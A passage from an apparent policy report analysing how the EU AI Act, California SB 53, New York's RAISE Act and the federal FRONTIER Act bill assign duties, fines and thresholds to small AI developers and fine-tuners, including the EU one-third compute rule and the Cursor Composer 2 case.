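| Priority in national sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Priority in an EU-level sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| Later deadlines for high-risk duties | Yes, like all firms | Yes, like all firms |

The documentation form reduces the time spent writing. Providers of high-risk systems must describe their system's design, data, testing and risks in a technical file. SMEs and small mid-caps may now give this information "in a simplified manner", on a form that the Commission must produce. Notified bodies, the organisations that certify products under EU law, must accept the form. But it must still cover every element on the Act's list, so a company still has to test its system before it can complete the section on testing. The saving is probably some staff time and legal advice on each application,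 out of a cost that the Commission estimated at only €6,000 to €7,000.

Simplifying quality management could save a small firm far more than any shorter form. The Act requires providers to scale their quality management system to the size of their organisation, and the Omnibus now mentions SMEs and small mid-caps by name. It also lets SMEs meet certain elements in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for microenterprises, the smallest class of firm. If simplification halved the cost of setting up a system, a firm starting from nothing would save €97,000 to €165,000.

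How much the simplified route will save depends on guidelines that the Commission has yet to write under the new provision. The law sets no deadline for them. They must not lower the level of protection, so they may mostly remove paperwork. The route is also closed to an SME with "partner" or "linked" enterprises. That can exclude a start-up once a larger company owns a quarter of it, even if the start-up has ten employees and no revenue.

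A smaller relief is a discount on certification. The European Commission's *Article 62* requires conformity assessment fees to be reduced in proportion to an SME's size and market, much as American regulators reduce fees for small device makers. The discount helps only firms that need outside certification, and the Omnibus did not extend it to small mid-caps.

### Penalties and general-purpose models

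The penalty cap for SMEs limits their fines but doesn't reduce their compliance costs. For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME it is whichever is lower, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The maximum is therefore €30,000 for a firm with €1 million in turnover and €300,000 for one with €10 million.

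The Omnibus gave small mid-caps the same treatment for these breaches and for misleading the authorities. For one with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for an ordinary breach fell from €15 million to €3 million. For banned practices, the maximum for small mid-caps remains €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher.

A low cap on fines makes it safer for an honest firm to enter the market, since one mistake is less likely to ruin it, but it may deter too little. The €30,000 maximum is less than half the annual cost of maintaining a quality management system, so a firm that looked only at fines would do better to skip the system and risk the fine. Authorities can also order a non-compliant system off the market, under rules reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For a company with one product, that may be worse than any fine.

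The lower cap does not apply to providers of general-purpose models. It is in Article 99 of the Act, which covers AI systems. Fines on model providers fall under Article 101, which the Omnibus did not change and only the Commission enforces. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no exception for SMEs.

A small company with €1 million in annual turnover can be fined at most €30,000 for most breaches as the provider of a CV-sorting tool, but up to €15 million as the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was, so a fine near the maximum is very unlikely. But an investor or insurer reading the law would see a theoretical liability of fifteen years' revenue.

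The Omnibus did not lighten the duties that those fines enforce either. The Act's preamble says that SMEs should have simplified ways of complying with the rules on general-purpose models, but the new documentation form and the scaled quality management apply only to high-risk systems. Small model developers therefore get the least relief from the rules on general-purpose models. Many fine-tuners, however, will not be subject to those rules at all.

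### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests its product under a plan agreed with a regulator. The company saves mainly by reducing uncertainty. It can ask what the law requires before spending money on the wrong compliance measures, and it has some protection from fines if it follows the regulator's guidance in good faith. It still has to do the compliance work, and applying and reporting take time.

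The best measurements come from finance. The UK's financial regulator has admitted firms to its sandbox in successive groups since 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses this staggered entry to compare firms that had entered with firms that had not. After entry, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The evidence suggests that the sandbox reduced both regulatory costs and investors' doubts about the firms.

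These effects are substantial, but they may not carry over to AI. A financial start-up often needs a licence before it can trade, so early contact with the regulator is very valuable. Most AI developers can publish without permission. Regulators also choose which firms to admit to a sandbox, and investors may treat admission as a sign of quality, a benefit that would shrink if every applicant were admitted. The study measured funding and survival, not how much a sandbox reduces compliance costs.

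Spain set up an AI sandbox before most other EU countries and selected twelve projects for it in 2025. The sandbox's main output so far seems to be a set of practical guides to the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Companies outside the sandbox can use the guides too, so the guides may save firms more money in total than the supervised testing does. Spain does not appear to have published a measurement of participants' costs comparable to the British one.

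Elsewhere, small firms will have to wait for a sandbox. The original Act gave every member state until August 2026 to open one, but the final text moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A company admitted that day would have only four months to use the sandbox and act on what it learned before the first high-risk duties apply.

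The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps. This sandbox is only for systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model would usually have to apply to a national sandbox, where small mid-caps have no priority.

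### Later deadlines

The delay to high-risk duties affects more firms than the other changes do. For uses such as recruitment, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

A delay postpones some costs and eliminates those that firms would have incurred in the meantime. Based on the CEPS estimate, maintaining a quality management system for sixteen months costs about €95,000. A delay also lets firms wait for the technical standards, which were late, so they can avoid paying for a system they would later have to rebuild. Large firms get both benefits too, but small firms are less able to afford doing the work twice.

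Some firms may escape the duties for much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches its CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and does not change the design could sell it to private employers for years without building a quality management system. This exemption may be the most valuable relief, and it is available to firms of any size. It also rewards firms for not improving their products, which suits AI developers badly because most replace their models often.

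### Verdicts on the Omnibus

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) projected total savings of €297 million to €433 million for businesses, public authorities and the public. It did not estimate the saving per small firm. The Commission carried out no new impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options to compare. The proposal would have ended the registration of certain systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk, as well as companies' duty to promote their staff's understanding of AI. The final law keeps both duties in a lighter form, so the actual savings are probably lower.

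ACT (2026), a trade association whose members include many small technology companies, welcomed the treatment of small mid-caps, which it had lobbied for. It was disappointed by the lack of relief on general-purpose models and the shortage of practical tools and templates. It called sandbox access "a promise, not yet a guarantee". ACT also doubted that there would be enough certification bodies by December 2027. If there are too few, a small firm could complete its paperwork and still wait months to sell its product.

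ACT objected that a later deadline does not make compliance cheaper, and it cited Commission impact assessments that put the cost of compliance for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. The objection is mostly right, but the figure looks like the supporting study's estimate for a quality management system, which the Commission left out of its own assessment, and people still confuse the two sources five years on.

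Lawyers reached similar conclusions. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises clients that the extension "does not materially reduce the work required". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judged the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought that Brussels had mainly given itself more time. Raposo considers the high-risk rules themselves excessive. People who think the rules are needed have the opposite complaint, that a job applicant rejected by a faulty tool in early 2027 will not have the protection the Act originally promised.

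The reliefs mostly adjust what each firm must do on its own, and few spread a fixed cost over many firms. Intellera (2022) recommended more cost sharing through the EU's digital innovation hubs and AI testing facilities, which could offer small firms common technical, legal and management services. If fifty firms shared a €300,000 set of procedures and test tools, each would pay €6,000, plus the cost of adapting them. EU chemicals law already makes firms share test data for a similar reason. Sharing would work best for refusal tests and documentation templates, which differ little between fine-tuners, and less well for expert tests of a particular model.

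## Which developers and models safety laws cover

Under most AI safety laws, whether a start-up or fine-tuner is covered depends on how much computation the developer used to train the model, how much the company earns, or how much it spends on development. The compute thresholds alone differ by a factor of a thousand, so the same model can create legal duties for its developer in the EU but not in California.

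### What the thresholds measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Lawmakers use it as a stand-in for ability, because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. For most language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose refusals several teams removed by accident, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.6 × 10^25.

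The thresholds are easier to compare in dollars. Suppose a developer rents chips at $2 an hour and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice.

| Operations | Where the threshold applies | Rough cost of the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, general-purpose models | $140,000 |
| 10^25 | EU, models with systemic risk | $14 million |
| 10^26 | California, New York, the federal FRONTIER Act bill | $140 million |

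These figures cover only the final training run. Staff, data and failed experiments cost extra, often a great deal.

Revenue mainly measures whether a company can afford to comply. It is also a rough guide to how many people use its products. Development spending shows how hard a company is trying to build advanced models, whether or not it sells anything yet.

An early version of SB 53, California's law on frontier models, included useful criteria for comparing the three. Under a clause described by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 53* (July 2025), officials revising the law's scope were to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them, whether the test was simple, and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

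Compute does well on the first two counts, since developers plan large training runs months ahead. But outsiders can seldom check the figure unless the developer publishes it. Revenue is the easiest to verify, at least for listed companies, but it can rise or fall while the model stays the same.

A law that bases duties on spending must define which spending counts. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. A laboratory that spends more on safety tests therefore moves slightly closer to the heavier duties.

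The experts Governor Gavin Newsom convened to advise California were lukewarm about compute thresholds. In a passage the committee quotes, they concluded that these thresholds may work best "as an initial filter to cheaply screen" for developers that deserve a closer look. Most American legislators have since followed that advice, using compute to decide which developers a law covers and their finances to decide how much it requires of them.

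### Tiers and duties

| Law or bill | Who must comply | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, above about 10^23 operations | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data |
| | The same, with an open-source licence | Copyright policy and training-data summary only |
| | Providers of models above 10^25 | All the duties in the first row, open-source or not, plus risk evaluation, incident reporting and security |
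| California SB 53 | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 | A short transparency report and incident reports |
| | The same, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also a published risk framework, risk assessments in the transparency report, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same two tests as California | Much the same duties, with a shorter deadline for incidents |
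| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, a bill) | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 | A transparency report and incident reports |
| | The same, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also a risk framework, a yearly audit, registration and a fee |
| | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also continuous assessment by a licensed outside body, which reports at least every six months |

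Illinois lawmakers also passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related". The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding to such rules.

The EU's lowest threshold is only a guide. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A start-up's speech-recognition model does not count as general-purpose, however much computation went into training it, because it does only one kind of task.

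The 10^25 threshold is also flexible. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing it. The Commission can also designate a model below it, based on evidence such as parameter count, training cost, test results and number of users. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having wide reach. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that fall outside the numerical criteria. None of the American measures in the table gives officials a comparable power over a model below 10^26.

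The EU's open-source exemption covers only developers who publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Licences that restrict use to research or make very large users ask for separate permission do not qualify, and the provider can't charge for access to the model. Developers who meet these conditions are exempt from the two documentation duties, which would otherwise require them to tell fine-tuners what is in the base model. A company that builds on an exempt model may therefore know less about it than one that builds on a commercial model.

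The FRONTIER Act's $50 million threshold for its middle tier is also lower than it looks, because it covers 36 months, or under $17 million a year, while California's $500 million threshold covers a single year. The spending test is the main limit on which companies the tier covers, since a company must have spent a third of a billion dollars a year on AI before the tier applies. Both tests count affiliates, so a ten-person laboratory that belongs to a large corporation is not exempt for being small.

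Under the bill, a yearly outside audit checks whether a developer follows its own risk framework, while in the top tier a licensed outside body judges whether the framework is good enough. It is sensible to reserve the second, more expensive review for the few richest companies, because doing it well requires scarce experts.

The lowest tier gets relief from paperwork and audits, but penalties do not depend on the tier. Any frontier developer, including the smallest, faces up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and reporting rules. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model from a developer of any size if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

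Below these thresholds, the laws require little or no safety testing. The EU's documentation duties for ordinary general-purpose models don't include risk evaluation. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models, and developers who train only smaller models have no duty to report. The clinical assistant that lost a third of its refusals was built on a 3-billion-parameter model, so it would fall far below every American threshold. The EU's rules for general-purpose models would not have required anyone to test it either, although other rules can apply to medical uses.

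### How California came to use revenue

California's first attempt, SB 1047 of 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that a law aimed at the largest models might give false reassurance because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

Its successor, SB 53, nonetheless kept the compute threshold. In early July 2025 the bill applied to anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. On 16 July the committee narrowed it by adding a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Anthropic had used the same figure nine days earlier in its proposal for a transparency law.

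That version of the bill placed duties only on "large developers", so a start-up that had trained a very large model but earned less than $100 million would have had no duties.

The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes several changes legislators made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, they raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and others, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, demanded amendments.

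But the final version also created the lower tier. The effect on a company depended on where it stood:

| Annual revenue of a developer above 10^26 operations | July 2025 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | No duties | Light duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Light duties |
| $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties |

The change thus helped mid-sized companies most. It slightly increased the burden on the smallest companies, which must now publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. That cost is trivial for a company that can pay $140 million for a training run.

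One revenue figure came from a company's proposal and the other from bargaining. Neither seems to be based on an estimate of what firms can afford or of the risk they create. That doesn't make them bad thresholds, but it gives other legislatures little reason to copy them, as New York did when it amended the RAISE Act.

The final law also made the threshold harder to change. The July version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General redefine who counted as a large developer. But if the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill allowed only a report to the Legislature. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and legislators decide whether to adopt them.

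Federal legislators first proposed California's revenue threshold and then dropped it. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have added audits and a three-year limit on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue. A month later, the FRONTIER Act replaced that test with its combination of spending and a much lower revenue threshold.

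### Developers that fit badly

The tests work well for a company such as Google, which passes all of them, and for the farm-software company, which passes none of the American ones. Other developers pass only some. The four examples below are invented, apart from the compute figure for the Chinese developer, and all offer their models in Europe and the United States.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
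|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A: 3 × 10^26 operations, $4 billion spent and $20 million earned over three years | Systemic-risk duties | Light duties | Light duties |
| Laboratory B: the same, but $60 million earned | Systemic-risk duties | Light duties | Middle tier |
| Chinese open-weight developer: 3.3 × 10^24 operations | Copyright policy and data summary | None | None |
| Efficient start-up: 5 × 10^25 operations, $150 million spent, $30 million earned a year | Systemic-risk duties | None | None |

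The two laboratories show why the federal drafters used spending as a test. Both have raised billions from investors and can fund a full safety team, yet under California's law they have only the obligations of a start-up. The FRONTIER Act catches Laboratory B but misses Laboratory A, because a developer must meet a revenue test as well as the spending test. A company that keeps its best model for internal research and sells nothing could spend $20 billion and remain in the lowest tier. Removing the revenue test would close that gap. The test seems to protect no one who needs it, since a firm that can spend $1 billion in three years can afford an auditor.

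The figure for the Chinese developer is for DeepSeek-V3, the base of DeepSeek's R1 model. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the formula above. In its July analysis, the Californian committee listed R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0. But the bill under analysis set its threshold at thirty times V3's training compute, so its definition of a frontier model did not fit the committee's list.

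A foreign developer is difficult to regulate even above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act covers anyone "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad enough to include a Chinese company whose models Americans download. But regulators would need that company's accounts to decide its tier, and a daily fine has little effect on a firm without American assets. An order to suspend a model doesn't affect the copies already on people's machines.

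The efficient start-up raises a different problem, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If it halves every eight months, a developer can do with 10^25 operations what took 10^26 operations 27 months earlier, or 17 to 47 months earlier across the plausible range.

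If last year's best model took 3 × 10^26 operations, matching it today would take about 1.1 × 10^26 at the central estimate, just above the American threshold. At the fast end of the range, it would take 5.7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold and would cost around $80 million in computing. So a company that matches last year's frontier by training from scratch is likely to be close to the threshold, and it is not small by ordinary standards. A compute threshold is a poor measure of the cheaper ways to catch up, which are training on a stronger model's answers and fine-tuning an open-weight model.

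Open-weight models were less than a year behind closed ones in late 2025, according to that year's International AI Safety Report. *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), an August article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, described Chinese open models as slightly weaker than the best American ones but much cheaper. Regulators should therefore expect any dangerous ability they find in a leading closed model to appear in a downloadable one within about a year. The developer of the downloadable model may be below every American threshold.

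### The federal dispute of 2026

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, attacked the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. In a post on X quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he granted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but said that, as written, it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

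Sacks repeated the point on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. Leading models now take roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks argued that rich laboratories could afford compliance more easily than smaller developers, who would become less competitive.

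Sacks is right that the 10^25 threshold can reach start-ups. Passing it takes about $14 million in computing, which a start-up can raise in a single round of investment. "Eventually" is also fair, because chips get cheaper and more companies will pass any fixed threshold each year.

Whether a compute threshold would hurt start-ups depends on what the law requires of developers above it. A transparency report like California's would take a start-up a few days, while a yearly audit could cost more than the start-up earns. Adding a spending test to the compute threshold would exempt nearly all start-ups from the audit. The EU already applies its heaviest model duties at 10^25 floating-point operations without a spending test, so the objection that thresholds burden start-ups applies more strongly there.

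Better training methods make models just below a fixed compute threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it, whereas cheaper chips are a reason to raise it. A regulator would therefore need the power to do both. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials may only raise the thresholds. The bill requires them to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency when they do so, although such gains are mostly a reason to lower a compute threshold.

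Safety advocates had nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic then promised changes, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Both complaints can be true, because a bill can cover too many developers and still give the government too little power over any of them.

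Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions. It can adjust to a company's size without a threshold, because a court can consider what was reasonable for a firm with those resources and that model. But a small developer may learn what was reasonable only after someone sues.

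### The White House exemption for open models

An executive order issued by the Trump administration in June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which the government may examine certain models up to 30 days before release. In August, officials described the framework to leading companies. It would cover only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, as measured by benchmarks, and would exempt American open-weight models, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the same exemption.

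Accounts differ on foreign models. 观察者网, citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt from testing. This is plausible, since exempting only American models would make little sense if the concern is what people can download. 新华网 added that open models could still be reviewed if their capabilities increased sharply.

Measuring ability directly avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds because it also covers capable models trained with little compute. But "state-of-the-art" is a relative standard, so an ability that triggers a review this year may not trigger one next year, when many models have it. Developers and officials might also disagree about which models meet the standard, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by 新华网.

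There is a reasonable argument for leaving out open models. California's expert group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do. If open models trail closed ones, reviewers will usually have found the same ability in a closed model months earlier. Most small developers in this field also rely on open models, and a 30-day delay could make a small team miss its chance in the market. Twenty-five organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, signed a letter supporting open-weight models and opposing early restrictions on them.

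The opposing argument is that open models most need review before release, because anyone can remove their refusals and nobody can recall a model once it is released. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models, and the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) called the exemption a setback for him. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would also gain commercially if open competitors faced the same delays.

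Small developers also can't read the review framework. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House has no plans to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that groups on the left and right wanted the text published. A start-up whose closed model is approaching the leading models' cyber abilities can't plan for the review, because only its largest competitors have seen the criteria.

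### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some of these difficulties would disappear if the law applied to companies rather than models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for applying the main duties to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as a possible threshold.

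They argue in part that training compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. Newer models gain much of their skill by reasoning for longer when they answer, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability. A threshold for each model can also lead to disputes about what counts as a new model.

They also argue that much of the risk lies in how a company works. It may protect its model's parameters poorly against theft, or use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders know about it. A duty that applies only when a model is released comes too late to address these risks. Supervisors oversee banks and insurers as whole businesses for similar reasons, since inspecting one loan or policy at a time would miss the combined risk.

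A threshold of $1 billion in annual spending would give small developers certainty about whether a law covers them. A university group or a ten-person company knows that it spends less than that, without consulting a lawyer or estimating its training compute. It could train a model by any method without wondering whether it had crossed the threshold.

Newsom's veto message contains the obvious objection that a small company may build a dangerous model. DeepSeek's example gives this some support, although DeepSeek is not a tiny start-up and spent far more on chips and staff than one training run cost. A spending test might even have covered DeepSeek where a compute test did not, if regulators could see its accounts.

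The reply is stronger when applied to fine-tuners. Someone who strips the refusals from a strong open-weight model spends almost nothing, so a company-based rule will never cover them. Defenders of the approach can answer that a compute threshold doesn't cover them either, and that no regulator could supervise thousands of anonymous accounts anyway. They can also point out that dangerous abilities tend to appear first at the companies that spend most. Closely supervising those companies would give everyone else up to a year's warning before open-weight models catch up. The warning is only useful if somebody acts on it, for instance by repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

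The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Its requirements for audits, registration and reports on internal use apply to the whole company, but only if the company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. This condition makes little difference for the largest companies, since any firm that spends $10 billion on AI has probably trained such a model. But it exempts a company that spends $2 billion on many models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations each, even if one of them is as capable as its rivals' largest. The middle tier could instead include any company with either large spending or a very large model with substantial funding behind it. This would cover the exempted company without adding duties for the start-ups that SB 53's revenue test was meant to protect.

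## When a fine-tuner becomes responsible for a model

Thresholds for compute and revenue are easiest to apply when one company trains a model from start to finish. Once a second company modifies the model, the law must also specify which of the two has to document it, test it and report accidents. The EU decides mainly by how much compute the second company used. American legislators have tried other rules, and lawyers disagree about what California's rule means.

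### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a fine-tuner as the provider of the modified model, and so responsible for it under the Act, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification used more than a third of the base model's training compute.

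A fine-tuner applying the test first checks that the base is a general-purpose model, which usually means one trained with more than 10^23 operations. The fine-tuner must also be acting on its own behalf, not the upstream developer's. If it works through the upstream developer's servers and never controls the parameters, the upstream developer may count as the modifier. The fine-tuner then compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the base model.

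Some upstream developers keep their training compute secret. A fine-tuner who can't be expected to know the figure, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. For a base model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For any other base model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold becomes a provider, but it has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary cover only the data it added. A provider outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative there. The obligations are much heavier if the base model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The fine-tuner must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on risk evaluation, incident reporting and security. The Commission reasons that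 the upstream developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

### The rule in numbers

The formula from the last section, six times parameters times tokens, works for modifications as well as for original training. Take a base model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token and whose developer trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

- Base model: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations
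- One-third line: about 10^24 operations
- Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^8 ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations

The fine-tune is about 50,000 times below the threshold, even though 100 million tokens is a generous amount of data, enough for 100,000 customer questions with long answers.

The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. In practice, a fine-tuner meets the threshold by training on a third as much data as the upstream developer did, which here means about 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold because, under a fixed one, the same dataset could make someone the provider of a large model but not of a small one.

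If the fine-tuner could not find out or estimate the base model's compute, the threshold in this example would fall from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 operations. It would be thirty times stricter only because the upstream developer had kept that figure secret. The fine-tune on 100 million tokens would still use only about 1/1,700 of the lower threshold.

Small firms are most likely to reach the threshold when they fine-tune very small models. One model in the Commission's annex has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train. Running a third as many operations would cost about $60,000 at the chip prices assumed earlier, although the firm would also need 12 trillion tokens of data. Reaching the threshold for the larger example would cost about $1.4 million.

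The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". In its answers to common questions, it says fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

### A coding model above the line

One of these exceptions seems to have appeared in March 2026, when Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor then confirmed it had built the model on Kimi. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, attributed roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute to Kimi and the rest to Cursor, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the same split but describes it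 as a share of pretraining.

If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the EU's threshold. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued the base model's general training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. The score on Cursor's own coding test rose from 36.0 to 61.3, and on the public Terminal-Bench from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi.

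The report gives no compute totals, so outsiders can't check Robinson's claim. The Commission's method could also lower the figure, because for models without systemic risk it counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the parameters. It is unclear whether that includes the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Even so, Cursor would cross the line if just over a ninth of its compute counted. It might have a better defence in arguing that a model specialised in coding is no longer general-purpose, but the Commission treats code as text, and Composer 2 also answers questions and writes plans.

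Cursor may even have crossed the threshold for systemic risk. The threshold is 10^25 operations, and the Commission counts the compute used to produce any parameters the developer took from someone else. Composer 2's total would be four times that of Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters per token. That total would exceed 10^25 if Moonshot trained Kimi on more than about 13 trillion tokens.

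Cursor trained Composer 2 on chips in three regions, so it is not a small developer in any ordinary sense. The case suggests that the one-third rule can identify companies that rebuild a model on a large scale. But the case depended on users noticing where the model came from, because a regulator has to know what a model's base is to compare the two.

### Changes below the line

Nearly all fine-tuners stay below the threshold, where responsibility is less clear. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update a model's documentation after a smaller change. Orrick infers that the duty stays with the upstream developer. But the Act doesn't require fine-tuners to tell the upstream developer what they changed, so the developer may be unable to update the documentation.

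Orrick recommends dealing with the problem by contract. An upstream developer could require its customers to report modifications, allow audits and cover any resulting fines. Such terms are realistic in a commercial licence between two companies, but an open-weight developer who added them could lose the Act's open-source exemption.

Orrick also sees an exception for fine-tuners who release a modified model under their own name, based on the EU's general guide to product rules, which the Commission cites. If the exception applied regardless of compute, the farm-software company and most others who publish fine-tuned models would become providers. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's assurance that such cases are exceptional, so fine-tuners probably don't need to worry much about this exception.

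Repeated modifications are a more practical concern, because the guidelines leave open whether several small changes by the same company count together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, started again from Kimi's published parameters, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If a company instead builds each version on its last one, its total could pass a third of the original compute after several years without any single large change.

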